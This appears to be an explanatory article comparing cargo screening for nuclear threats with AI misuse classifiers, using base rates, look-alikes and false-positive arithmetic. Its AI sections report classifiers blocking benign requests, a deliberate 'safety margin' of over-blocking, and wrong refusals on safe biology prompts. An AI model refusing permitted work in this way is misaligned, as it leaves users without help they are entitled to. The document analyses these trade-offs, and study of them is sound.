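# Benign look-alikes and false-positive rates: from cargo screening to misuse classifiers for AI queries

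## Screening for rare threats: the terms and the arithmetic

Screening for rare threats means inspecting a large number of mostly harmless things to find the very few dangerous ones. Customs officers screen shipping containers for smuggled nuclear weapons and radioactive material. Companies that run large AI models screen user requests for attempts to get help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. In both settings, the question is whether screening can catch nearly every threat without stopping too much harmless traffic.

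A cargo scanner detects a property that bombs have, such as great density, but some harmless goods have it too. If those goods are rare, officers can open every container that sets off an alarm, but if they are common, there will be more alarms than officers can check, however good the scanner is at finding bombs. In *Analysis of the Frequency and Detectability of Objects Resembling Nuclear/Radiological Threats*, Henderson (2019) asked whether the objects in ordinary cargo that resemble nuclear threats are rare enough for existing scanners to do the job. AI developers face a similar question, because a vaccine researcher and a would-be attacker may ask about the same pathogen in much the same words.

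### What the screens do

A cargo X-ray scanner sends X-rays or gamma rays through a closed container to a detector on the far side. The detector records how much of the beam gets through at each point, and software turns the readings into a picture (a radiograph), much like a medical X-ray. Dense materials made of heavy atoms block more of the beam, and uranium and plutonium are among the densest and heaviest. The Congressional Research Service's *Detection of Nuclear Weapons and Materials* says a bomb would therefore stand out in a shipment of food or paper, though an operator might overlook it among other large, dense objects. Sabatino (2026) told a US congressional committee on behalf of the customs agency, in *Smarter Borders, Safer Nation*, that newer drive-through systems send scans to remote command centers, where officers look for anomalies. Following up on an anomaly takes much longer.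 *Maritime Cargo Security* (2025), from the congressional auditors at the GAO, explains that officers may move the container to an examination station, take out the contents and search them, and then either seize contraband or release the goods. A *second check* is a slower or costlier test like this one, which staff apply only to items flagged by the first screen.

A radiation portal monitor is a drive-through station that detects radiation coming out of a container and emits none itself. Many monitors use large sheets of plastic that give off light when gamma rays strike them, which electronics convert into pulses and count. The plastic is cheap and sensitive, but it cannot show which radioactive material produced the rays, and plenty of ordinary goods contain some. Kitty litter, tile and granite can all set off a monitor, and a customs officer has to resolve each of these "nuisance alarms",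 as Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Radiation Detectors at U.S. Ports of Entry Now Operate More Effectively, Efficiently* (2016) explains. Officers can do this with a handheld instrument, included on the EPA's list of port security equipment, that identifies the radioactive substance behind an alarm. Sandia National Laboratories' *Redesigning radiation monitors at U.S. ports* puts the number of portal monitors in the United States at more than 1,400, and officers use them on all incoming vehicles and containers. Radiography complements the monitors. A smuggler can hide radiation from a portal monitor by packing the source in lead, but the lead then shows up on a radiograph as a large, dense object.

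An AI misuse classifier is an automated system that reads requests to an AI model, its answers or its internal activity, and flags suspected misuse. It is usually a smaller AI model itself. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the AI company Anthropic trains one. The developers write plain-language rules that separate permitted content (such as explaining the properties of household chemicals) from restricted content (such as acquiring restricted chemicals). A language model then generates many examples under each rule, and the classifier learns from them to score text for harmfulness. In that system, one classifier scored the request, and another scored the answer as the model wrote it and cut it off if the score passed a set threshold.

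Later designs add a second check, as ports do. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) screened all traffic with a classifier that uses little compute and passed only suspicious exchanges to a more accurate one that uses more. In one version, about a tenth of the traffic went on to the second stage. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes classifiers that monitor patterns inside the model as it works. When those patterns suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer while a separate check assesses whether the content is harmful. Systems also differ in how they handle flagged requests. Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to its Claude Fable models, checking the user's words and the files and search results that the model reads. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* says that most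 requests blocked by these classifiers can go to a less capable model instead of being refused, which the company calls *fallback*.

### Streams, signatures and look-alikes

A screen's *stream* is everything that passes through it in normal operation. At a US port, a portal monitor's stream is practically every container. An X-ray scanner's stream is usually narrower. According to Henderson, officers X-ray about 5% of containers entering the United States. They choose those containers based on intelligence about the shipments. A rate measured on one stream may be quite wrong for another, even at the same port.

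The *signature* of a threat is the set of measurable features the screen uses to recognise it, such as a dense patch of a certain size on a radiograph, a raised count of gamma rays, or certain wording and subject matter in a request. A *look-alike* is a harmless item that shows the signature. Granite is a look-alike for a portal monitor, and for a while the question "What is protein?" was a look-alike for Claude Fable 5. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that this question alone triggered a switch to a weaker model. By the time the article appeared, the same question got a normal reply.

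So an item is a look-alike only relative to a particular threat and a particular screen. If engineers adjust the screen, the set of look-alikes changes even if the traffic stays the same. This happened at the ports, where Pacific Northwest National Laboratory cut nuisance alarms by changing the monitors' settings. Any figure for *look-alike frequency*, the share of the stream made up of look-alikes, needs the threat and the screen stated beside it.

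Most screens also have a threshold for flagging. A screen that flags everything catches every threat but is useless. Raising the threshold clears harmless traffic but eventually lets some threats through. The people who set it may deliberately accept more of one kind of error. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that are very likely benign but that the company's classifier still blocks out of caution.

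### A worked example

Suppose a country receives 50,000 containers a day and X-rays all of them, and the scanner flags 2% of harmless containers, roughly what Henderson found for several model weapons in one port's traffic. Officers must then deal with 1,000 harmless containers a day. If one real nuclear threat arrives each year, there are about 365,000 false alarms for every real threat.

The remaining terms are easiest to see over ten years, with one more assumption, that the scanner catches nine threats in ten.

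| Ten years of containers | Real threats | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 3,650,000 | 3,650,009 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 178,849,990 | 178,849,991 |
| Total | 10 | 182,499,990 | 182,500,000 |

The *detection rate* is the share of real threats that the screen flags, here 9 out of 10, or 90%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless items that it flags, here 3,650,000 out of 182,499,990, or 2%. Cargo researchers usually call this the false-alarm rate. Each rate uses a single column of the table, so neither depends on the ratio of threats to harmless items.

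The other terms use both columns. The *base rate* is the share of all items that are real threats, here 10 in 182.5 million, or one in 18.25 million. The *flag rate* is the share of all items flagged, here 2.000005%. It is nearly identical to the false-positive rate because the nine real threats flagged add almost nothing to the 3.65 million false alarms. *Precision* is the share of flagged items that are real threats, here 9 in 3,650,009, or about one in 406,000.

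Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same precision without the table. Write b for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false-positive rate. Then:

precision = (d × b) / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

The numerator is the share of the stream that is both threatening and flagged. The denominator is that share plus the share that is harmless and flagged. When threats are very rare, the formula is approximately b × (d / f). The ratio d / f is 90% over 2%, or 45, so an alarm makes a container 45 times more likely to hold a threat. That is strong evidence by most standards, but the starting chance was one in 18.25 million, so the chance after an alarm is still only about one in 406,000.

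The daily volume in the example is rough. Henderson gives about 50,000 containers a day for the United States. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Cargo Security and Examinations* reports more than 11 million sea containers a year, or about 30,000 a day, with another 11 million arriving by truck and 2.7 million by rail. The Washington Examiner's *Tariffs, smuggling, and the US-Mexico border wall* reports 88,582 truck, rail and sea containers on a typical day in fiscal 2024. A 2% false-positive rate would produce about 600 false alarms a day at 30,000 containers and about 1,770 at 88,582. Scanning on this scale is plausible. Sabatino reported that US officers scanned over 17 million sea containers, rail cars and vehicles in fiscal 2025, compared with 18.25 million containers a year in the example, although the 17 million includes passenger vehicles.

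### Base rate and look-alike frequency

The scanner's precision is only one in 406,000 mostly because threats are so rare. With one threat a year, reaching a precision of one half would require a false-positive rate of about one in 20 million, or a single false alarm every 13 months across the entire country. That is an unrealistic standard for an X-ray machine. Whether the scanner is practical for the port depends on how many harmless containers it flags, which is 1,000 a day, and on how quickly officers can clear them.

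The two numbers have different causes, which we can see by changing one cause at a time. First, suppose smugglers start sending one threat a day instead of one a year, while the other cargo and the scanner stay the same. The base rate rises 365-fold, and precision rises with it, from one in 406,000 to about one in 1,100. The officers' workload hardly changes, because they still have the same 1,000 harmless containers to open each day.

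Henderson mentions a port that serves a nearby mine and handles many containers full of dense ore. If such a port again faces one threat a year and 50,000 containers a day, but look-alikes make up 20% of the stream instead of 2%, the scanner stops 10,000 harmless containers daily. The screen is then probably unworkable, even though the danger from smugglers is the same.

| Case | Real threats a year | Look-alike frequency | Harmless containers stopped a day | False alarms per threat caught |
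|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1 | 2% | 1,000 | 406,000 |
| More smuggling | 365 | 2% | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| Port near a mine | 1 | 20% | 10,000 | 4.1 million |

If the screen and the harmless traffic stay the same, precision depends only on the base rate. The amount of harmless traffic the screen stops depends on how common look-alikes are, and not on the base rate, as long as threats remain a tiny part of the stream. More look-alikes also lower precision, as the last row shows.

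A researcher can measure look-alike frequency without knowing how often terrorists ship nuclear weapons, which nobody knows. The measurement requires only a description of the signature and a sample of ordinary traffic. The researcher runs the screen over the sample and notes the flag rate, q. Some of the flagged items might be real threats, but they cannot make up more of the stream than the base rate, b, so the true look-alike frequency must lie between q − b and q. In the container example, that range is too narrow to matter. Henderson assumed that the images held no threats and treated every resemblance as a false alarm. That assumption looks safe, because at one threat in 18.25 million containers, a sample the size of Henderson's (122,500 images) would have less than a 1% chance of containing any. The detection rate is harder to measure because that requires real or simulated threats.

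The upper limit also holds for AI traffic. Cunningham and colleagues reported that their system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, so the harmless exchanges it flagged were at most 0.05% of the total, whatever share of users meant harm. The lower limit is less secure, because if as many as one exchange in 2,000 were a real attempt at misuse, every flag could in principle be correct, and we could infer little about look-alikes from the flag rate.

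A test set cannot replace a sample of the stream being screened. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that OpenAI's model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts and correctly answered 99% of safe ones. If a refusal counts as a flag, and anything short of a correct answer to a safe prompt counts as a false alarm, the detection rate is 66% and the false-positive rate is about 1%. On a set with equal numbers of each kind, precision would be above 98%. In a stream where one prompt in a million was high-risk and the rest resembled the safe ones in the test, there would be about 15,000 wrong refusals for every correct one. The 1% would also change, because real users mostly ask about things far from biology, and the test prompts could be written without knowing how often users come near it.

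## How often ordinary cargo looks like a nuclear threat on an X-ray image

A large piece of uranium or plutonium leaves a dark patch on a radiograph, but for years nobody knew how many harmless containers had such patches too. In *X-Radiography of Cargo Containers*, Katz, Blanpied and colleagues (2007) proposed searching cargo for dense objects and tested the idea by simulation. They put a plutonium sphere in a container crowded with iron balls that stood in for engine blocks, and the sphere still showed up as a small spot of very strong absorption. They had no real cargo to examine, so they could only reason about look-alikes. They expected few if the beam came from above, because shippers lay long, heavy goods flat. They thought a beam from the side would often pass lengthwise through harmless metal and raise false alarms, which would force officers to unload the container.

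Henderson (2019) replaced this guess with a count, using images from a scanner that X-rays containers from the side. Henderson presented the work in *Analysis of Radiographic Images to Improve Radiological/Nuclear Threat Detection in Commercial Cargo*, a talk at a workshop for the US customs agency, and described it as the first analysis of a large set of cargo images to find how often objects resemble shielded nuclear threats.

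### Why average density does not answer the question

Researchers had already studied how dense cargo is, but only on average. In *Analysis of Recent Manifests for Goods Imported through US Ports*, Descalle, Manatt and Slaughter (2006) used shipping records instead of scans. They took every container import on 14 busy days between July 2004 and June 2005, almost half a million records, and divided the weight of the goods by the volume of the containers. The mean density was just under 0.2 grams per cubic centimetre, about a fifth that of water. Furniture, toys and clothes, which made up much of the traffic, had densities of around 0.1. The team expected X-ray scanners to clear most containers easily and leave a small fraction for a second check. They could not estimate that fraction because each record described a commodity, not a container, and when goods filled only part of a container,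 they could not tell what else was in it.

Birrer, Divin and colleagues (2016) used 483 scans of real shipments in *Characterizing X-ray Attenuation of Containerized Cargo*. They wrote software to find the cargo in each image and calculated its mean thickness, expressed as the thickness of steel that would block the beam equally. In an undated poster, *Characterizing Density and Complexity of Imported Cargos*, Birrer, Divin and colleagues classed 13% of real cargo as high-density and 53% as both light and simple in structure.

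Average density can rank containers in the wrong order for inspection. Suppose a 20-foot container, which holds about 33 cubic metres, carries only a one-tonne cube of steel. Its average density is 0.03 grams per cubic centimetre, far below the mean for US imports, but the cube is 50 cm thick, which is more steel than the scanner in Henderson's study could penetrate. A second container carries 20 tonnes of flour, spread evenly. Its average density is 20 times higher, but the beam passes through the equivalent of only about 18 cm of steel, and no part of the image is darker than the rest. An officer looking for a hidden bomb would want to open the container with the steel cube.

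Henderson made the same objection to the earlier surveys. Averaging dense regions with empty space makes dense cargo look rarer than it is. It also doesn't show how large the dense regions are, which matters because screening for weapons means checking whether enough dense material lies together in one place.

### The images

The study used 122,500 images of containers on rail cars entering a European port, which Henderson's talk identifies as Rotterdam. About half the containers were 20 feet long and half were 40 feet. About 20% were empty, and the rest held a wide variety of goods. Researchers at University College London had already used the images to train software that spots cars in containers. Those researchers and the scanner's manufacturer, Rapiscan, gave Henderson access to the images.

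Each pixel covers a square about 5 mm across at the middle of the container. Henderson cropped out the rail car and the blank space around the container, then discarded the 3.1% of images that came out the wrong size or had other anomalies. The count of 122,500 excludes them. The scanner also imaged each container with a weaker beam, but Henderson based the published results on images from the stronger beam, which penetrates further.

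### From a model threat to a count

Henderson first chose three kinds of threat. The first was bare nuclear material: a 100 cubic centimetre sample (less than half a cup), a sphere of plutonium and a sphere of uranium. Each sphere was just below critical mass, the amount that can sustain a chain reaction. The second was model warheads from earlier research on detection. Henderson modelled each warhead with and without a dense outer layer, which makes the warhead much easier to see. The third was lead shields that could hide a radioactive source from a radiation monitor.

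The next step was to work out how each threat would look to this particular scanner. For every pixel, the scanner records how much of the beam's energy gets through, on a scale that runs from 0 to 65,535:

T = 65,535 × (signal with cargo in the beam) / (signal with nothing in the beam)

The signal falls roughly exponentially as the material gets thicker, and some elements block more of the beam per gram than others. To put everything on one scale, Henderson converted each value of T to the thickness of steel that would produce it. A pixel with a value of 20 cm might show 20 cm of steel, a thinner piece of lead or a much thicker stack of paper.

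Noise complicates the comparison because a few pixels with falsely low values can break one dark patch into several smaller ones. Henderson estimated the noise from the real images, added it to the simulated ones and repeated the simulation about a thousand times for each threat. Some real images also had faint vertical stripes, where fluctuations in the beam lowered the apparent thickness by about 4%. The simulations used a 10% reduction to be on the safe side.

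Henderson then searched the real images for dark patches. Software marked every pixel above a threshold, such as 25.6 cm of steel, and joined marked pixels that shared an edge into regions. The threshold was lower for smaller threats, because they block less of the beam and leave fainter patches.

Henderson measured the size of each region in two ways. The *effective area* is the number of pixels in the region multiplied by the area of one pixel. To find the *effective radius*, the software draws the smallest upright rectangle around the region, then measures the radius of the largest circle centred on the region that fits inside the rectangle. A disc 14 cm across has an area of about 154 square centimetres and an effective radius of 7 cm. A horizontal bar 40 cm long and 4 cm high has almost the same area, 160 square centimetres, but an effective radius of only 2 cm. Testing the radius therefore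 excludes many long, thin objects that would pass a test of area alone. This does not always work, because tilting the bar by 45 degrees greatly enlarges the rectangle and raises the effective radius to about 15 cm.

The last step was to find the largest region in each image and compare it with the threat:

look-alike frequency = (containers whose largest region is at least as large as the threat) / (all containers)

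The words "at least" make this definition broad. A container with a solid wall of steel slabs counts as a look-alike for a warhead, although an officer might dismiss it at a glance. Henderson therefore considered the resulting false-alarm rates somewhat pessimistic. A working system could also use an object's shape and its position in the container.

### The results

The table gives the percentage of containers that matched each type of nuclear material or device. Henderson assumed that none of the containers held a real threat, so these percentages are also the method's false-alarm rates.

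| Model threat | 20-foot, by radius | 20-foot, by area | 40-foot, by radius | 40-foot, by area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete uranium device | 0.86% | 1.88% | 0.80% | 1.66% |
| Complete plutonium device | 1.22% | 2.09% | 0.85% | 1.67% |
| Near-critical uranium sphere | 1.49% | 2.51% | 0.87% | 1.68% |
| Uranium device without dense outer layer | 4.18% | 12.82% | 0.90% | 2.45% |
| Near-critical plutonium sphere | 40.78% | 39.99% | 10.09% | 10.03% |
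| Plutonium device without dense outer layer | 75.77% | 78.04% | 32.32% | 38.56% |
| 100 cubic centimetre sample | 89.80% | 100.00% | 59.94% | 100.00% |

Complete devices and the uranium sphere matched between 0.8% and 2.5% of containers. Henderson summarised this as a false-positive rate of about 2% or less, which is roughly the limit that cargo security schemes have tried to stay under to keep ports moving. Two of the figures for 20-foot containers are slightly above 2%, at 2.09% and 2.51%, but both are measured by area, and a port could use the radius instead. Averaged over the two container sizes, the uranium sphere matched about 1.2% of containers by radius and 2.1% by area. The limit is also approximate, and Henderson had put it at 3% in the preprint of the study.

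Shorter containers produced more look-alikes for nearly every threat. The plutonium sphere, for example, matched four in ten of the 20-foot containers and one in ten of the 40-foot ones. A 40-foot container has twice the volume of a 20-foot one but may carry only about 10% more weight, so shippers tend to fill it with bulky, light goods and send stone or metal in the shorter ones.

The results support part of what Katz and colleagues predicted for scanners that image cargo from the side. Their simulated threat was a plutonium sphere slightly smaller than Henderson's. Harmless cargo often causes false alarms when scanners search for an object of that size, but seldom when they search for a complete weapon. Their proposal also used a more powerful beam than the Rotterdam scanner, so the comparison is only rough.

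The 78% figure for the stripped-down plutonium device is uncertain because Henderson's article gives the object's threshold as 15.6 cm of steel in the results but 25.6 cm in the list of test objects. The difference matters because, at 25.6 cm, the slightly larger uranium sphere matched only 1.49% of 20-foot containers by radius. Henderson calls the device's false-alarm rate unacceptably high, which fits the lower threshold, so the error is probably in the list of objects.

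### The choice of threat sets the false-alarm rate

These figures all come from the same scanner, images and software, but the false-alarm rate ranges from under 1% to 100% depending only on the threat. At 50,000 containers a day, with Rotterdam's mix of sizes and the radius as the measure, a search for the uranium sphere would stop about 590 harmless containers, a search for the plutonium sphere about 12,700, and a search for the 100 cubic centimetre sample about 37,400.

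Small threats have more look-alikes partly because many harmless objects are at least as large as they are, but mostly because the search has to accept fainter patches. Two of Henderson's model objects had the same effective radius, 9.8 cm, but different thresholds. At a threshold of 21.2 cm of steel, 14.9% of 20-foot containers matched, compared with 1.3% at 25.6 cm. Size made less difference, since raising the required radius from 7.5 to 16 cm at the 25.6 cm threshold reduced the matches only from 1.5% to 0.8%.

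One of the study's sample images, of a 20-foot container with pallets of goods stacked two high, shows why the threshold has so much influence. The stacks block about as much of the beam as 20.5 cm of steel. With the threshold at 19.5 cm, the software picks out whole pallets as dense objects. At 25.6 cm, it finds only specks about a centimetre across, caused by noise or uneven packing. When Henderson inserted the simulated plutonium device into this image, the software found it easily at the higher threshold. Much ordinary heavy cargo is just below the density at which a complete weapon stands out, so lowering the threshold modestly makes a large part of the port's traffic look like a threat.

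A port that screens for several kinds of threat will have a false-alarm rate at least as high as that of the threat with the most look-alikes. Screening for all the complete devices and the uranium sphere produces no more false alarms than screening for the smallest of them alone, because they share a threshold and any region large enough to match the largest also matches the smallest. Adding the 100 cubic centimetre sample would mean opening most of the containers in the port.

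Yet the US government had set that sample as its detection target. Bentley's *Database of High-Z Signatures in Cargo* describes a federal programme that built two prototype scanners and tested them in 2009 and 2010. The scanners had to detect a 100 cubic centimetre cube of heavy metal anywhere in a container, with no more than three false alarms per 100 scans. Henderson's count suggests that no scanner could do this by looking for dense regions alone. The prototypes were instead designed to identify the material by scanning each container with X-rays of two energies, which heavy and light elements absorb in different proportions. In one of Bentley's examples, a test object was nearly invisible among car engines on an ordinary radiograph but stood out when software compared the two scans.

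Later research suggests that this approach has limits. In *Fundamental Limitations of Dual Energy X-ray Scanners for Cargo Content*, Lalor and Danagoulian (2023) calculated how different elements would appear on these scanners. They found that two materials can sometimes give exactly the same pair of readings, even on a perfect, noise-free scanner, so current commercial scanners cannot identify nuclear material by its element. The scanners can still, in principle, recognise heavy metals as a group. *Atomic number estimation of dual energy cargo radiographs* (Lalor and Danagoulian, 2024) reports the first experimental results from a new method of estimating which elements a scan shows.

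If scanners could reliably pick out heavy metals, the look-alikes would be different goods, mainly shipments of lead and tungsten. Descalle and colleagues found that these made up a very small fraction of US imports, although their figures missed some lead and tungsten parts. This suggests that such a screen could search for a much smaller target than Henderson's without too many false alarms. Nobody seems to have counted these look-alikes in real traffic the way Henderson counted dense regions.

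The high figures for plutonium in the table matter less than they seem to, because Henderson intended radiography to be used alongside radiation monitors. The monitors would probably detect unshielded plutonium by the neutrons it gives off, and radiography would be used to find shielding. The model shields in the study matched from under 1% to about 25% of containers, with the heaviest shields matching the fewest. Henderson concluded that the two methods together could deter a broad class of smuggling, but did not conclude that they would find small samples of nuclear material.

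### Errors in the count

Some of the look-alikes were parts of the container itself. When Henderson plotted the share of containers with a region above a given size, the curves for the highest thresholds levelled off at somewhere between 0.6% and 1.8%, then dropped sharply at a large size. The images showed that the regions causing this plateau were parts of the container's frame that the trimming had failed to remove. About 0.7% of containers of each length had such a region with an effective radius of about 55 cm.

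These leftover pieces of frame may account for much of the false-alarm rate for the larger threats. By radius, 0.80% of 40-foot containers matched the complete uranium device, so if 0.7% were pieces of frame, only about one container in 1,000 held cargo that resembled the device. For the uranium sphere in 20-foot containers, the same subtraction reduces the rate from 1.49% to about 0.8%. These are only estimates, because a container with a piece of frame in the image might also hold dense cargo. Henderson thought software could ignore the frame automatically and that the rate for larger threats could plausibly fall below 1%.

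The container itself partly explains the result for the small sample. Measured by area, 100% of containers matched the sample, although about a fifth were empty. Matches in the empty ones must have come from the container's structure or from flaws in the image. Better trimming would bring the figure below 100%, but the measurements by radius suggest it would still be far too high to use.

Counting the discarded images could instead raise the false-alarm rate. A port cannot discard awkward scans, so officers would have to rescan or open those containers. In the worst case, where they opened every one, a rate of 2% would become about 5%, but many of the discarded images may only have been badly cropped. Empty containers also lower the overall rate because they rarely trigger an alarm. In a port that handled only full containers, a rate of 2% could rise to as much as 2.5%.

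With about 61,000 containers of each length, the sampling error is small. A measured frequency of 1.49% has a standard error of about 0.05 percentage points. Errors in the model of the scanner could be larger, because Henderson had no scans of known nuclear material and no list of what the containers held. Henderson checked the model against the steel walls of empty containers, which have a standard thickness. The model predicted a reading of 55,870 on the scanner's scale, and the images averaged about 55,900. The model was less accurate for very dense material, where it slightly overestimated how much steel the beam could penetrate. Henderson therefore kept all the thresholds at 25.6 cm or lower, well below the manufacturer's limit of 31 cm.

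### No measured detection rate

The study measured false alarms but not how often a scanner would catch a real weapon. Henderson claimed a very high probability of detection in a talk to the customs workshop, but this claim is based on simulation. The simulated threats had no container walls or cargo around them. These would make a real threat look larger, so Henderson treated the simulated sizes as minimums.

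This argument has a small gap because Henderson set the cut-off for each threat at its average simulated size, and noise made the size vary by up to a few percent. Without surrounding material, roughly half the scans of a threat would therefore fall just short of its cut-off. A port could lower the cut-off slightly to allow for this. Doing so would add few false alarms for the larger threats, because at the high threshold the number of look-alikes barely depends on size.

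Only scans of real objects can settle the question, and the earlier government tests used them. Bentley reports that the testers hid objects made of lead, tungsten and uranium in containers and gave each of the two prototypes more than 8,300 chances to detect one. Tests like these can measure a detection rate directly, but they are a poor guide to how often ordinary cargo looks like a threat, because the testers chose the cargo. They packed the containers with 18 kinds, including T-shirts, tyres, cement and engines, which represented about 70% of the most common cargo types. They chose these to cover a range of densities, not to match the mix in real trade. Rare and unusual loads were missing, and some of those may be the most likely to resemble a weapon.

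Henderson used real traffic but imaginary threats, while the government programme used real test objects in staged traffic. A full assessment would run the same screen on real traffic and real test objects. Henderson rated the technique at level 2 on the US Defense Department's nine-level scale of technological readiness, and the scanners themselves at 8 or 9. Henderson recommended taking images of realistic threat objects, which might have to be done in a classified setting.

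### One port's traffic

Henderson stated that the conclusions apply only to the traffic in these images. All the containers arrived at Rotterdam by rail, so they were a particular subset even of that port's traffic. Many were probably leaving Europe by sea, whereas the American policy debate is about imports, largely from Asia.

The mix of container sizes alone can change how often cargo resembles a nuclear threat. In the import records that Descalle and colleagues studied, about 70% of entries with a known container size listed 40-foot containers and 24% listed 20-foot ones. If look-alikes were as common in each size as in Rotterdam, the plutonium sphere would match about 18% of American containers, compared with 25% in Henderson's images. The figure for a complete uranium device would hardly change. Contents also matter. The large share of furniture, toys and clothing in US imports suggests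 that dense look-alikes might be rarer there, while a port that ships ore or stone could have far more.

The scanners also differ. US officers take many of their radiographs with weaker machines, whose X-rays cannot penetrate enough material to distinguish a weapon by its density. Henderson's false-alarm rates would not apply at a port with such machines, even if its cargo were identical to Rotterdam's.

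Henderson called for the same analysis at other ports, noting that images of other cargo traffic had not previously been available to the public or to academic researchers. No study appears to have since repeated or disputed the count. The work would require only access to scans that customs agencies already make, with no nuclear material or new equipment.

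## Harmless radioactive cargo and the retuning of radiation monitors

In Henderson's X-ray survey, the false-alarm rate changed with the threat while the scanner stayed the same. At American ports, by contrast, engineers changed how radiation portal monitors analyze radiation, and most of the false alarms at seaports disappeared even though ships kept bringing in the same kinds of goods.

### Chance alarms and nuisance alarms

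A portal monitor counts gamma rays, some of which always come from the ground, the road surface and the sky. This background fluctuates by chance. If a lane averages 1,000 counts a second, the count will typically vary by about 30 in either direction, and occasionally it will jump far enough to set off an alarm with nothing unusual in the lane. Geelhood, Ely and colleagues (2003) call this a statistical false alarm in *Overview of Portal Monitoring at Border Crossings*. A threshold three standard deviations above the average limits such alarms to roughly one vehicle in a thousand. Officers can clear most of them by sending the vehicle through a second monitor, because the same fluctuation is unlikely to happen twice.

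A nuisance alarm will usually recur if the container is scanned again, because the cargo really is radioactive. Granite contains uranium and thorium, as do many clays used in ceramics. Some potters have coloured their glazes with uranium, and fertiliser made from phosphate rock contains uranium from the rock. Each tile or bag is very slightly radioactive, but a container may hold several tonnes of them. Officers learn nothing new by repeating the measurement, so they have to find out what the material is.

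People cause nuisance alarms too. A patient recently treated with a radioactive medicine can give off far more gamma radiation than some threats do, according to the *Nuclear Smuggling Detection and Deterrence FY 2016 Data Analysis Annual Report* (2017). The report comes from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which analyses data from monitors that the United States has helped other countries install. Raising the alarm threshold would therefore not separate dangerous sources from harmless ones, because it would clear the weakest sources first, and some of those could be threats.

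A few false alarms are neither nuisance alarms nor statistical ones. X-ray machines near a portal monitor can set it off, and in one of ORNL's examples a monitor went from about six alarms a day to fewer than one after technicians put up shielding. But Geelhood and colleagues found that nuisance alarms outnumber statistical ones in cargo traffic, so the false-alarm rate there depends mainly on what people ship.

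### Counting radioactive goods in shipping records

An alternative to Henderson's method of estimating look-alike frequency is to list the goods known to set off a screen and count them in shipping records, without scanning anything. Baciak, Sandness and colleagues (2011) did this for goods arriving in the United States by sea, in *Analysis of International Commodity Shipping Data and the Shipment of NORM* (naturally occurring radioactive material). They searched a commercial database of imports for all of 2006, with over 4.5 million records covering about 7.2 million containers, using the codes traders use to classify goods.

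| Goods | Containers in 2006 | Share of containers studied |
|---|---|---|
| Ceramics | over 225,000 | 3.1% |
| Granite | 59,427 | 0.8% |
| Fertiliser | 5,763 | 0.08% |
| Bentonite, the clay in most cat litter | 26 | under 0.001% |

The last row is surprising because cat litter is one of the largest causes of false alarms at monitors inside the United States. The country makes more litter than it uses, so almost none arrives by ship. Cat litter would rank near the top of a list of look-alikes based on experience at an inland checkpoint, but the entry would be nearly useless at a seaport.

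Together these goods filled about 4% of the containers, but the true alarm rate could be well below that. A trade code identifies the goods, not how radioactive they are. The uranium content of granite typically varies tenfold, and some slabs fall outside that range. The fertiliser count includes purely nitrogen-based products, which do not cause these alarms. A container of crockery packed in foam holds much less ceramic than a container of floor tiles. A load that sets off one monitor may also pass another with a higher threshold.

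Other gaps in the count have the opposite effect. Baciak and colleagues left out bananas and coffee, whose radioactivity comes from potassium, because they judged that modern monitors could screen it out. They also had to leave out about 30% of the trade, mostly goods that shared a container with others or had no recorded container size. The database also contained errors, such as an entry listing many containers of plastic tableware from Singapore with a total weight of zero. So 4% is neither an upper nor a lower limit on how often a monitor would alarm.

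ORNL's *Nuclear Smuggling Detection and Deterrence FY 2018 Data Analysis Annual Report* (2019) gives measured alarm rates abroad, from 837 monitors in 32 countries. The monitors alarmed on 1.66% of the traffic at seaports, 0.33% at vehicle crossings and 0.04% at airports. ORNL attributes the high rate at seaports to bulk shipments of ceramic tile, some fertilisers and abrasives, which Baciak and colleagues did not count separately. The seaport rate is less than half of 4%, but the two figures come from different ports, years and trade routes, so we cannot use the gap to infer what share of American tile and granite sets off an alarm.

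### Differences between ports

Alarm rates vary widely around these averages. In fiscal 2018, rates for whole sites ranged from nearly zero to above 3%, depending on the cargo. Rates varied even more between individual lanes. In fiscal 2016, about 62% of vehicle lanes had alarm rates of 1% or less, while 2.5% had rates above 10%.

The shipping records help explain this, because they show that different ports handle different cargo. Stone, ceramics and glass filled 13% of all 20-foot containers bound for the United States in 2006, but only 7% of those from Singapore. Most of the 20-foot containers of ceramics came from Europe and South America and held building materials such as tiles. Almost all the 40-foot ones came from Asia and held mainly tableware, sinks and toilets. An extreme case is uranium ore, a legal cargo that a radiation monitor ought to flag. Only 161 containers of it arrived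 during the year, on seven voyages, and all of them went to Philadelphia or New Orleans. Only officers at those two ports needed to consider uranium ore, and they would see it in batches.

Container size also matters. By Baciak and colleagues' figures, ceramics or granite filled roughly one in ten 20-foot containers but only about one in 60 of the 40-foot ones. Henderson's dense look-alikes were also more common in short containers, so a port that handles many of them can expect more false alarms from both kinds of screen.

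### Judging radiation by its energy

The simplest rule is to count all the gamma rays and alarm when the total is too high, but then granite and uranium can trigger the same alarm. Gamma rays also differ in energy, and even the cheap plastic detectors in a portal monitor can sort them roughly into energy bands. Natural radioactivity in cargo comes from much the same elements as the natural background, so a load of tile raises the count in every band by about the same proportion. Weapons-grade uranium and plutonium give off relatively more low-energy rays, which changes the balance between the bands.

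As an invented example, suppose a monitor sorts rays into two energy bands, and a truck of ordinary cargo produces 600 low-energy and 400 high-energy counts a second.

| Cargo | Low-energy counts | High-energy counts | Total | Low ÷ high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goods | 600 | 400 | 1,000 | 1.50 |
| Ordinary goods and a load of tile | 900 | 600 | 1,500 | 1.50 |
| Ordinary goods and a little enriched uranium | 750 | 410 | 1,160 | 1.83 |

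A monitor that alarms when the total passes 1,200 stops the tile and lets the uranium through. If it alarms when the ratio passes 1.7 instead, it stops the uranium and lets the tile through. The tile is just as radioactive, but it no longer resembles a threat on the measure the monitor uses. Radioactive goods can still partly mask a threat under the second rule, since tile and uranium in the same container would give a ratio of only 1.72.

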